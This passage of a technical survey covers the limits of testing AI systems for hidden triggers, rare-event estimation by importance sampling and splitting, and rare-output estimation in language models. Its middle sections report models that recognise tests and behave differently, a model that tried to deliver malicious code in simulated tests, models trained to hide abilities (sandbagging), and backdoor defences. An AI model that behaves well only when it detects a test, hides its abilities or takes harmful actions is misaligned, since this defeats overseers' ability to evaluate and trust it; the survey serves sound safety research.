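Another of Srivastava's theorems concerns a tester who has a probe, a program that inspects the model's internal activity and guesses whether an input is a trigger. Let α₁ be the share of triggers that the probe recognises, α₀ the share of other inputs that it correctly passes, and γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1. A probe that guesses at random has γ = 0 and a perfect one has γ = 1. According to the theorem, the tester can estimate the risk to within r, with probability at least 1 − η, from

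m ≥ 18 ln(12/η)/(γ²r²)

inputs from use and equally many from testing. If the probe is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, an estimate to within 0.01 with 95% probability takes about 1.5 million of each.

Using a probe avoids the limits of testing less than it seems to, because the method assumes inputs from the operational distribution. A tester who can run the system on such inputs and see which runs fail doesn't need a probe. Counting failures in about 18,400 runs gives the same accuracy, by the same inequality that Srivastava uses.

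The proof also makes a mistake when it corrects the measured losses for the probe's errors. If a probe misses half the triggers but never raises a false alarm, the measured loss on triggers is already right, yet the correction doubles it. The proof therefore does not establish the stated number of samples.

The correction for trigger frequency is sound. If the probe flags a share q of the inputs in use, the true share of triggers is (q − (1 − α₀))/γ. For example, if the 90% probe flags 18% of inputs, 10% are triggers. The tester can estimate this share to within 0.01 with 95% probability from about 29,000 inputs, without observing any failures. But someone must first measure α₁, which requires examples of triggers.

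### How far the argument reaches

These limits all concern the worst case, and Srivastava acknowledges that they don't imply typical trained models have hidden triggers. The cryptographic constructions in particular require someone with a motive to build them, since a programming mistake is unlikely to produce a check for digital signatures.

Physical systems also tend to respond smoothly. A car that starts a millimetre further left usually ends up about a millimetre further left. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, say that learning to control a system without endangering it is impossible in general without further assumptions. In a system with jumps, for instance, a slight change in the policy can change the behaviour drastically. They therefore assume a limit on how fast the dynamics and the policy can change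 with their inputs. This assumption is common in control engineering and would exclude a sudden jump like the test system's.

But the closed loop includes software, and a single if-statement can make a program change its behaviour abruptly. A ReLU network is continuous, but four ReLUs with large enough weights can produce a spike in the action near x = 0.9 that is almost indistinguishable from the defect. The plant may not be smooth where safety is at stake either, because collisions and a tyre's loss of grip are also abrupt.

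### Systems that recognise a test

A system that can detect when it is being tested may behave well only during tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during that test. The fraud became public in 2015, after researchers measured emissions from cars on the road.

In Srivastava's notation, such a system has ε = 0, because no test contains the trigger, and δ = 1, because the trigger is the absence of a test. The bound is then L/4, no matter how many tests the system passes.

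Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, develops this case for language models. Besides its ordinary input, the model receives a signal correlated with being tested, such as the style of the prompts. The signal needn't identify tests perfectly. If a model's behaviour depends on it, good test results show only that the model belongs to a class of models that behave alike in testing, some of which may behave badly elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro used ordinary fine-tuning to train a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when an equivalent prompt did not. A model can also come to depend on such a signal by accident during training, and its test results would look the same.

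Current models pick up on signs that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models and found that it differed between test prompts and ordinary ones in all of them. Given one prompt of each kind, a simple probe identified which was the test more than 70% of the time. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a report for the UK AI Security Institute, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in 60% of simulated tests. Later Anthropic models did so in at most 1%, but the researchers couldn't tell whether those models were better behaved or better at recognising tests.

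Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models recognise tests, notes that a model may behave badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. When Anthropic tested two newer models in a simulated cybersecurity incident, the models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

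But recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in how they complied with requests, and another in which models that mentioned being in a test behaved much as they otherwise would. These findings are reassuring about the models studied, but they also come from tests, and deliberate concealment can be hard to detect. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that testers looking for models trained to hide their abilities at first classified only one of five correctly.

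### Assumptions that escape the bound

The bound does not apply if the tester assumes something that rules out one of the two systems, or assumes that the trigger is no more common in use than in testing.

A tester can assume that test conditions resemble those in use. Let τ be the largest difference between any event's probability in testing and its probability in use. The failure probability in use is then at most τ higher than in testing. To claim a failure probability below 1% in use, the tester needs τ below 1%, however many tests the system passes. Records of actual use can support this assumption for common conditions, but not for rare ones or for changes that haven't happened yet.

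This assumption must cover everything the system can sense, including signs that it is being tested. Engineers can limit those signs for a controller that receives only position and speed, because they can feed it values recorded in real use. A language model that reads documents and explores a computer network has far more clues, and nobody can list them all.

A limit on the system's complexity can also make it possible to catch a trigger when it appears. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. An attacker alters a function so that its output changes on one randomly chosen trigger and on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. A defender then sees either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which.

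The defender uses a few random samples to predict the function's correct output on the given input, and raises an alarm if the actual output differs. Repeating this with fresh samples and taking a majority vote makes the defense more reliable. The chance of error is roughly proportional to ε times the VC dimension, which measures how varied the possible functions are. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the functions can label with every pattern of yes and no. For functions that output yes on a single interval and no elsewhere, it is 2, because no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one.

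On the test system, a few recorded actions suggest that the policy should output −0.45 at x = 0.9. A defective policy outputs 1.1 instead, and a computer can detect the difference before carrying out the action. If the defect is in the plant, the action looks normal and the fault appears only when the state jumps to 2.

Christiano and colleagues also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence of this kind works for all circuits of realistic size. So the defender has to know that the function is simple, just as a tester who relies on smoothness has to know how fast the system can change. Passing tests can't establish either fact, because a system with the hidden failure would have passed them too. The evidence has to come from the physics of the plant, the code, or restrictions that engineers build into the policy.

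## Estimating rare failures by importance sampling and splitting

Importance sampling and splitting use the warning signs that many failures give to estimate failure probabilities too small for random testing to measure. For example, a car that crashes in dense traffic usually has near misses in lighter traffic, and a tester can use these to choose tests more likely to cause a crash. Testers cannot rely on finding a failure that gives no warning, however they choose their tests.

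### The cost of plain sampling

The plain way to estimate a failure probability p is to make N random runs and divide the number of failures by N. The standard error of this estimate, as a fraction of p, is

√((1 − p)/(pN)) ≈ 1/√(pN).

Since pN is the expected number of failures, estimating p with an error of 10% takes about 100 failures. If p is one in a million, the tester needs about 100 million runs. Testing is already a burden at the higher failure rates seen in robotics. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports that a policy for the four-legged robot Go2 failed in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs. At that rate, 100 failures would take about 280,000 runs.

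The survey by Corso and colleagues distinguishes estimating the probability of failure from two easier tasks, which are enough for some testers. Falsification means finding any run that fails, usually by searching for conditions that lower a score, such as the smallest distance between two vehicles during the run. Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failing run with the highest probability. Neither task measures how often the system fails. For example, the most likely failure might have a probability of 10⁻⁷, while a thousand others with probabilities of 10⁻⁸ each add up to a hundred times as much.

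### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester makes dangerous conditions more common in the tests and then corrects for having done so. Let x stand for everything random in a run, such as the start and the disturbances. Let r(x) be its density in the distribution of interest and q(x) its density in the tests, and let F(x) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't. Then

P_fail = ∫ F(x) r(x) dx = ∫ F(x) · (r(x)/q(x)) · q(x) dx.

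The second integral is an average over runs drawn from q, so the tester can estimate it by drawing N runs from q, adding up the weights w(x) = r(x)/q(x) of the runs that fail, and dividing by N. A failure that is 50 times as common in the tests as in use gets a weight of 1/50. The estimate is correct on average as long as q gives every failure that can occur in use some chance of occurring in the tests.

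Suppose someone testing the defective test system suspects a defect near 0.9 and draws half the starts from [0.89, 0.91] and the other half from the whole interval [−1, 1]. The tests then hit the defect about 50 times as often, and an error of 10% takes 2 million runs instead of 100 million. If the tester wrongly concentrates half the starts around 0.5, the defect gets only half as many starts as under plain sampling, and the same accuracy takes 200 million runs. The increase is limited because half the starts still come from the original distribution, so no weight can exceed 2. The tests of the Go2 policy also used a mixture that gives every scenario some chance of being drawn.

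The best possible q contains only failures, in their natural proportions:

q(x) = F(x) r(x)/P_fail.

Every run then fails and has the same weight, P_fail, so a single run gives the exact answer. Writing this distribution down requires knowing P_fail and every failing x, so practical methods try to approximate it instead.

The weight of a run with many random steps is a product of one factor per step. If a gust of wind normally occurs in 10% of steps and the tester raises this to 20%, each step with a gust contributes a factor of 0.5 and each step without one contributes 1.125. Over 20 steps, a run with ten gusts has a weight of about 0.003 and a completely calm run has a weight of 10.5. With hundreds of steps, the weights can differ so much that a few runs dominate the estimate.

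The tester can calculate the weights without the equations of the plant or the policy, so the method works on a black box. But the tester must control the random conditions and know their real distribution.

### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein developed in the 1990s, searches for a good q automatically. The tester needs a score that tells how close each run came to failing, and a family of distributions to choose from. The tester then repeats these steps:

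1. Draw runs from the current distribution.
2. Keep the most dangerous tenth, or all the failures if more than a tenth of the runs failed.
3. Choose the member q of the family that maximises the sum of w(x) log q(x) over the runs kept.

If the family consists of normal distributions with a fixed spread, the last step sets the new mean to the weighted average of the runs kept.

If gust strength is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a system that fails when the strength exceeds 4.75 has a failure probability of 1.02 × 10⁻⁶. In the first round, the most dangerous tenth of the gusts are above 1.28 and average 1.76, so the second round draws gusts from a normal distribution centred at 1.76. The next three centres are 3.32, 4.80 and 4.95. With the centre at 4.95, more than half of the runs fail, and about 540 runs give an estimate with an error of 10%. With 1,000 runs in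 each of the four search rounds, the whole procedure would take fewer than 5,000 runs instead of 100 million.

### Multilevel splitting

Splitting leaves the distribution of the disturbances unchanged and makes copies of promising runs. The tester chooses levels of increasing danger, L₁ to L_K, where reaching L_K means failure. Since a run that fails has also reached every lower level,

P_fail = P(L₁) × P(L₂ | L₁) × … × P(L_K | L_{K−1}).

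Each factor can be large even when the product is tiny. The tester starts n runs, known as particles, records the fraction that reach L₁, and replaces the rest with copies of the successful ones. Each copy restarts from the state where the original reached the level and continues with fresh disturbances. The tester repeats this at each level and multiplies the fractions. If only the start of a run is random, fresh disturbances aren't available, so the tester shifts the copied start slightly and accepts the change if the new run still reaches the level.

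In the ideal case, all particles at a level behave like independent runs. The squared relative error of a fraction with true value pᵢ is then (1 − pᵢ)/(npᵢ), and the squared errors of the factors approximately add up. With six levels of probability 0.1 each, the failure probability is one in a million and the total is

6 × 0.9/(0.1n) = 54/n.

An error of 10% requires a relative variance of 0.01, which takes 5,400 particles per level. Six levels therefore need about 32,000 runs, roughly 3,000 times fewer than plain sampling.

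*Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) notes that, for a given number of levels, the error is smallest when all the factors are equal. Testers rarely know in advance where to put such levels, so adaptive splitting sets each one from the results by repeatedly discarding the least dangerous particles. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014) prove in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* that the estimate is still correct on average, however many particles the tester discards at a time. When the tester discards one of n particles at a time, the squared relative error is about ln(1/p)/n for a failure probability p. For a probability of one in a million, 1,400 particles and about 20,000 runs in total give a relative error of about 10%.

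A poor score can eliminate this advantage. *On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2018) shows that, with many particles, the variance per particle lies between the ideal value, p² ln(1/p), and 2p(1 − p), twice that of plain sampling. Where it falls in this range depends on how well the score predicts a run's chance of going on to fail.

Splitting can find the test system's defect only if a particle lands in it by chance. A natural score for a run is its largest distance from zero. Outside the defect, this equals the starting point's distance from zero, so the particles move toward −1 and 1, while the defect lies at 0.9. Another score would do no better, because runs outside the defect contain no information about where it is. The cross-entropy method has the same limitation.

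### A failure region that the tests miss

An estimator that finds one failure region but misses another is more dangerous than one that finds no failures, because it gives the tester a failure probability that looks precise but is far too low.

Suppose the system in the gust example also fails when a gust from the opposite direction is stronger than 4.29. The probability of this is 0.000009, nine times that of failure in the first direction. Suppose also that weaker gusts from that side do no visible harm, so the scores lead the cross-entropy method only towards the first region. The final distribution, centred on 4.95, produces a gust below −4.29 about once in 10²⁰ runs. The tester therefore reports a failure probability of 0.000001 with a standard error of 10%, which suggests a range of about 0.0000008 to 0.0000012. The true probability is 0.00001, ten times the estimate.

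In theory, the estimate is still correct on average, but only because the average includes rare gusts from the missed side. A single such gust would have a weight of more than 10¹⁴ and push the estimate far too high, but nobody will ever make enough runs to see one. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove that this happens generally when a tester centres a normal distribution on one of two failure regions. The estimate settles near the probability of the region found, and the error calculated from the data stays small.

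Repeating the whole procedure may not reveal the mistake. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested a simple rule for balancing a pendulum against random pushes. The pendulum can fall left or right, and 5 million plain runs gave an estimated failure probability of 1.96 × 10⁻⁵. One of their methods, using a single sampling distribution and 50,000 runs, usually found only one of the two ways to fall. Over ten repetitions, its estimates were on average 51% too low, with a standard deviation of only 2 percentage points. With two sampling distributions, each could cover one direction, and the typical error dropped to 10%.

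The fix worked because the extra distribution covered a second failure region, but with an opaque policy, nobody knows how many regions there are. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) studies a two-dimensional problem with three failure regions, using 100 million plain runs as the reference. An existing cross-entropy method missed the third region, near which the score changes abruptly. The paper's method samples from heavy-tailed distributions, which produce distant values more often. This makes it less likely to miss a region, but it still can't rule out a small one far away.

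Plain sampling provides a check that needs no score. If n random runs produce no failure outside the known region, the zero-failure bound limits the total probability of the missed regions to about 3/n, with 95% confidence. In the gust example, a million random runs would almost certainly expose the missed region, because the tester would expect nine failures there. But showing that missed regions add less than 0.000001 to the failure probability takes about 3 million runs without such a failure. Importance sampling therefore saves few runs for a tester who wants a certificate and can assume nothing about the failure regions.

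### An upper bound from monotonicity

Arief and colleagues designed Deep-PrAE to give an upper bound on the failure probability that holds even if the first search misses a region of failures. They describe each run by a list of hazard levels, such as the strengths of several disturbances, each zero or greater. They assume orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if a run fails, any run in which every hazard level is at least as high also fails.

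Under this condition, one passed run proves that every milder run is safe. In the gust example with one dangerous direction, a pass at strength 4.7 proves that the failure probability is at most 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, because a stronger gust is no more likely than that. With two hazards, a pass at (3, 2) proves that the rectangle between (0, 0) and (3, 2) is safe. The method counts everything outside these rectangles as a failure, so it can overestimate the failure probability but can't miss a failure region.

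The tester first collects runs, for example with the cross-entropy method, and trains a neural network to separate passes from failures. The program then moves the network's boundary until its safe side lies entirely inside the proven rectangles. Next, an optimiser finds the most likely points in different parts of the remaining region, and importance sampling centred on these points estimates the region's probability. This last stage needs no further simulation, because the network classifies each sample. The network also gives the region a simpler shape. In one driving test, importance sampling needed 42 centres with the network's boundary, compared with 5,644 for the raw rectangles.

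The guarantee applies to normally distributed conditions and has the form

Pr(estimate < (1 − ε)P_fail) ≤ δ.

The number of samples it requires grows only as a power of log(1/P_fail). For plain sampling, the number grows in proportion to 1/P_fail.

Arief and colleagues tested the method on a two-dimensional problem with failure probabilities as low as 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴ and beyond. They calculated the true values by importance sampling with full knowledge of the failure set. A cross-entropy method with one normal distribution gave about half the true value while reporting an error below 5% in most cases. Adaptive splitting was 30% to 40% too low. Deep-PrAE's upper bounds were correct throughout, even though it learned from the runs of the faulty cross-entropy search. (A cross-entropy method with two normal distributions also did well.)

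In the driving test, a car with a rule-based controller followed a human-driven car for 60 seconds. Plain sampling produced no crash in 10,000 runs, so the researchers had no true value to compare with. They calculated that Deep-PrAE could assess a crash rate of about 10⁻⁸ in 400 seconds, while plain sampling would take 3.7 months. They describe the scenario as only close to monotone, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it.

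Tests can refute monotonicity with a single failure at a milder hazard than one the system passed, but they can't establish it. On the defective test system, with distance from zero as the hazard, assuming monotonicity would lead us to conclude wrongly from a pass at 0.95 that 0.9 is safe. A learned policy could easily break the condition, for example by braking for a large obstacle and ignoring a small one. *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates* (Bousquet, 2024) reviews several upper bounds that rely on geometric conditions and finds such conditions inherently hard to check.

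### Experiments on learned policies

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2018) tested neural networks controlling a simulated racing car and a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. The tester could choose the track or the starting posture but saw only whether the run failed. The cross-entropy method and splitting need a measure of how close each run came to failure, which a yes-or-no result doesn't provide. The humanoid failed only about once in 110,000 runs, so there were also too few failures to learn from.

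Uesato and colleagues avoided this problem by training a second network on records from earlier versions of the same policies, which had failed much more often during training. The network predicts the probability of failure, f(x), from each starting condition x. To find a failure, they drew many random starts and ran the policy from the one with the highest prediction. To estimate the overall failure probability, they accepted random starts with probability proportional to a power of f(x), then weighted the results to correct for the uneven sampling. The square root is the best power when f is exact and the policy sometimes fails and sometimes passes from the same start.

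| | Racing car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to find a failure, plain sampling | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Runs to find a failure, guided | 5 | 33 |
| Runs to estimate the failure probability, plain sampling | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Runs to estimate the failure probability, guided | 750 | 15,000 |
| Plain runs used to establish the true value | 5 million | 20 million |

Guidance made the search for a failure 198 times faster for the car and about 3,100 times faster for the humanoid. It made the estimates, which had to be within a factor of three of the true value 95% of the time, only 14 and 34 times faster. The search figures are medians over five policies. An estimate is harder to speed up because the tests must cover every kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first.

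The large plain samples provide good evidence that the guided tests didn't miss an important region in these two cases. For a new policy, the method depends on the policy failing in similar ways to its earlier versions. That is plausible if training gradually removes old weaknesses, but training can also introduce new ones. Checking this directly would require the long plain test that the method is meant to avoid.

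O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, applied the cross-entropy method to a full driving simulator. A car with a learned policy drove about 2 km of a Californian motorway among five other cars, which were driven by networks trained to imitate recorded traffic. Each run's score was its minimum time to collision. The tester could vary about 500 parameters, including 404 weights in the network that drove the other cars. The search moved towards settings that boxed the tested car in and made the cars behind it faster.

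For a policy without camera input, the researchers used 1.3 million plain runs to establish a reference value. The rarest event they measured occurred 12.4 ± 3.1 times per million runs. With 100,000 runs, the cross-entropy method estimated this rate at 19.8 ± 8.9 per million, and plain sampling estimated it at 20 ± 14.1. Across all the thresholds tested, the cross-entropy method reduced the variance by a factor of 2 to 16.

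These figures leave out the search for the sampling distribution, which used 100 rounds of 5,000 runs. If the tester had used all 600,000 runs for plain sampling, the standard error would have been about 4.5 per million, half that of the cross-entropy estimate. The search is worthwhile only if it is short or if the tester can reuse its result. For a second policy that drove from camera images, O'Kelly and colleagues used only 20,000 search runs. With 50,000 further runs, the standard error for the rarest event was 18 per million, compared with 46 for plain sampling. They had no larger sample to check that result against.

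Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, used reinforcement learning to train the surrounding traffic to challenge the car being tested. Nearly every moment in ordinary traffic is harmless, so a learner gets almost no useful signal. The researchers therefore removed the harmless moments from the training data. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024), which develops the idea further, explains that the remaining critical moments are joined together, so the signal from a crash passes directly back to the decisions that led to it.

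Feng and colleagues reported that their environment made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. They also tested a real car running the Autoware driving software on motorway and city test tracks, with simulated traffic added to what the car perceived. The speed-up is much larger than O'Kelly and colleagues', but this doesn't show that the method is better, because the two experiments used different cars, traffic and definitions of failure.

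Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. Earlier methods used some runs to fit such a model and others to estimate the failure probability, whereas their method uses the same runs for both. In their tests, it was more accurate than competing methods when the number of runs was limited.

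Accuracy on test problems isn't enough for a certificate. Bousquet points out that most guarantees for such methods hold only as the number of runs grows without limit, and argues that certification needs a bound that holds for the number of runs actually made. Dietrich and colleagues propose an importance-sampling estimator with such a guarantee. Any guarantee of this kind needs a limit on how large or variable the weights can be, because if the samples miss a region with enormous weights, the data won't show it. A tester can ensure a limit by mixing a fixed share of the original distribution into the sampling distribution, since with a 10% share, for example, no weight exceeds 10.

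### When the simulator is wrong

All these methods estimate the failure probability in the simulator. O'Kelly and colleagues note that their result is meaningful only to the extent that the tester can estimate the real distribution of traffic. An error in that estimate makes the weights wrong, and more runs don't correct it.

Rare failures are especially sensitive to such errors. In the one-sided gust example, if the real standard deviation of the gusts is 1.1 instead of 1, the failure probability is about 7.9 × 10⁻⁶, nearly eight times the simulator's value, but the estimate's reported error is still 10%. A few hundred measured gusts would be enough to detect the wrong standard deviation, but they would provide little evidence about whether gusts above 4.75 follow the normal distribution. Even 10,000 measurements would probably include none above 4.3, so the failure probability depends on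 an extrapolation.

If better measurements become available, the tester can often keep the old runs and recalculate their weights with the new r(x), as long as those runs covered the conditions that now matter. Reweighting can't correct a simulator that computes the wrong outcome, such as one whose equations leave out the test system's defect.

Feng and colleagues put a real car among simulated traffic, which removes errors in the model of the car, although the traffic model may still be wrong. Falsification is less sensitive to errors in the traffic model because, as O'Kelly and colleagues point out, a search can find dangerous scenarios even when the model gets their frequency wrong. Engineers can then reproduce those scenarios on a test track.

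## Rare outputs of language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the network calculates a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A program then takes the token with the highest logit or draws one at random, favouring those with high logits. In this section, a run is one response, and it fails if the response has some stated property, such as containing instructions for making a weapon.

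Rare failures are harder to study in text than in physical systems because words can't be varied by small amounts. A tester can make a gust of wind slightly stronger, but changing one word can reverse the meaning of a prompt. The developer can read all the weights, but nobody understands how the model works well enough to prove what it will do on every input.

Language models also get far more queries in use than in testing. Safety tests typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, whereas ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, as Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) note in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. A failure that occurs once in a million responses would then occur about 2,500 times a day. To show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below one in a billion, a tester would need 3 billion responses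 without a failure. ChatGPT produces that many in little more than a day, but a test of that size would be about a million times larger than an ordinary safety test, and someone would have to check every response.

### A task with known answers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, asked how well a tester can estimate such probabilities with too few runs to observe the failure. Given a model M, a distribution D of inputs and a target token t, the task is to estimate

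Pr(M(x) = t), with x drawn from D.

The model always outputs the token with the highest logit, so only the input is random. Wu and Hilton used eight input distributions, including strings of hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code and English words in random order. In all eight, each token is independent of the others. The models were small transformers, the usual type of network for language, with one, two or four layers.

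Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution to find the true probabilities. They then chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The targets were harmless, but they could stand in for dangerous outputs because their probabilities were known. Each estimation method could use about 65,000 runs. Plain sampling usually finds nothing in that many runs, since even a token with probability 10⁻⁵ appears only 0.66 times on average.

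### Searching for inputs

Wu and Hilton tried two forms of importance sampling that search for inputs producing the target. Their token-by-token search changes how often each token appears at each position i in the input. If pᵢ(x) is the normal probability of token x there, the search draws it with probability proportional to

pᵢ(x) · exp(sᵢ(x)/T).

Here sᵢ(x) estimates, from the slope of the network's output, the average amount x adds to the target's logit. T controls how strongly the search favours tokens with high scores. Because the search treats each position separately, it can miss a target that appears only when, for example, the last two input tokens match.

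Wu and Hilton's random-walk search can find such combinations. It replaces one token at a time and spends more time on inputs that give the target a high logit. They adapted it from an attack that looks for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.

Both searches rely on the slope leading to the inputs that produce the target. If a search misses some of these inputs, the estimate is usually too low, and if it finds none, the estimate is zero.

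### Recombining activations

Another of their methods, quadratic logit decomposition, can estimate the target's probability without finding an input that produces it. Just before the output, the network reduces the whole input to 512 numbers, called activations, and calculates the logits from them. The tester records these activations for n random inputs and splits each set into a part a, along one chosen direction, and a remainder b. Pairing every a with every b gives n² artificial sets of activations. The estimated probability is the share of these sets that give the target the highest logit.

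Suppose the target appears only when a and b both have unusual values, each of which occurs for one input in 10,000. If a and b are independent, the target's probability is 10⁻⁸. A sample of 65,536 inputs contains about 6.6 unusual values of each, but probably no input that has both. Recombining every sampled a with every sampled b gives 4.3 billion pairs, of which about 43 have both unusual values, so the estimate is the correct 10⁻⁸.

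But if the unusual values of a and b never occur together, the true probability is zero and the estimate is still 10⁻⁸. The method therefore depends on the two parts being independent. Wu and Hilton chose parts that are uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. When they used many more inputs, the method's accuracy improved but levelled off below that of the searches, so they concluded that the independence assumption was the main limitation.

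They scored each estimate q against the true probability p with the formula

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss is 0 for an exact estimate, 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high, and 6.7 for one ten times too low. The table gives the average losses.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same estimate for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
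| Token-by-token search | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Random-walk search | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The top row shows roughly what plain sampling can achieve with this number of runs. Both searches did better than recombination, but Wu and Hilton were still interested in methods that don't search. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit number. A search can't feasibly find an input that produces a particular hash, but treating the hash as random gives a probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁶ that a given input produces it.

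The losses in the table also depend on a correction that a tester could not make in practice. The formula gives an infinite loss for an estimate of zero, which the searches often returned, so Wu and Hilton adjusted all the estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities.

### Splitting carried out on activations

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without this correction. Their scoring rule stays finite when the estimate is zero:

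loss = p^(α−2) · ∫ (t − p)(t + c)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to q.

The tiny constant c keeps the loss finite, and α sets how heavily underestimates are penalized. With α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low gives the same loss as one ten times too high, about 3. With α = 2, the loss is the same as Wu and Hilton's apart from c. When Parulekar and Liu used α = 1.5, they set c to 3.5 × 10⁻¹², so an estimate of zero for a token with probability 10⁻⁷ gives a loss of about 334.

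They also introduced a new method, which applies multilevel splitting to the activations. Splitting needs to shift its particles slightly, which is difficult with text but easy with activations because they are continuous numbers. The method works as follows:

1. Record the activations for 65,536 random inputs and fit a probability distribution to them.
2. Take 2,000 of the recorded sets as particles, and score each by how far the target's logit is above or below the highest other logit.
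3. Discard the lowest 60% and replace them with copies of the rest.
4. Move every particle in 900 small random steps that follow the fitted distribution, rejecting any step that takes the score below the current level.
5. Repeat the scoring, copying and moving until the target has the highest logit, then multiply the fractions that survived each round.

Reaching a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 rounds, since 0.4²³ is about 0.7 × 10⁻⁹. The table shows the average losses for both values of α.

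| Method | α = 1.5: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | α = 2: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting on activations | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,550 |
| Recombined activations | 67 | 54 | 47 | 7.9 | 2,020 | 857 |
| Token-by-token search | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| Random-walk search | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |

The searches now rank last because they returned so many zeros. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the recombination code, which improved that method's results. If underestimates and overestimates are equally bad, splitting is best, although almost tied with recombination for the two-layer model. If underestimates are worse, recombination is best because it tends to overestimate.

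A certifier would normally prefer an estimate that is too high, but recombination doesn't give an upper bound. For hexadecimal inputs and the two-layer model, recombination's average loss with α = 2 was about 14,600. Under this rule, the loss from an overestimate can't exceed about 20, even if the estimate is 1, so some of the estimates must have been far too low.

The true probabilities are uncertain too. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so the estimate of its probability has a relative standard error of 48%. Splitting did best on the rarer tokens, and recombination was better in the two larger models for tokens with probabilities above about 5 × 10⁻⁷. Splitting took 300 to 400 times as long as recombination.

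Splitting relies on the fitted distribution staying accurate far beyond the recorded activations. Parulekar and Liu tested this with 12 tokens, using hexadecimal inputs and the two-layer model. When they fitted a normal distribution, 92% of the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. That share fell to 8% with their usual distribution, which makes extreme values more common, and to zero with an even heavier-tailed one. The method may also produce activations that no real text would cause. Parulekar and Liu state that their results are estimates, not certified bounds.

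These experiments differ greatly from how deployed models are used. Even GPT-2 Small, released in 2019, has 12 layers, and people don't write prompts by drawing tokens independently. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer worried about a single output token could filter it out. Most of the behaviour that worries developers takes a long response or a series of actions.

### Complete responses to one prompt

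Several research groups have since estimated the probability that a complete response to a fixed prompt fails, where the randomness comes from token sampling. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) alter the weights of a copy of the model so that the copy fails more often. They then draw responses from the copy for importance sampling, and can calculate the importance weights exactly.

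Yang and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and Gemma-2, with 2.6 billion. They chose events whose probabilities they could check independently, such as the appearance of particular tokens. For such events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the computation for altering the copy. The method assumes that the altered copy covers all the likely ways to fail.

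*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate the probability of harmful responses, with 5% of the samples that plain sampling needs. For some queries, a harmful response appeared only after 10,000 or more attempts.

Liu and colleagues apply splitting to unfinished responses. At several points during generation, their program groups the responses by how likely each one seems to end in failure. It continues about the same number from each group and adjusts their weights to compensate. They prove that the estimated probability of failure is correct on average, no matter how the program forms the groups.

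An estimate of the failure probability that is never negative and is correct on average can exceed 20 times the true probability at most 5% of the time. The tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at least a twentieth of the estimate. But the same reasoning gives no upper bound, because a method that nearly always returns zero can still be correct on average.

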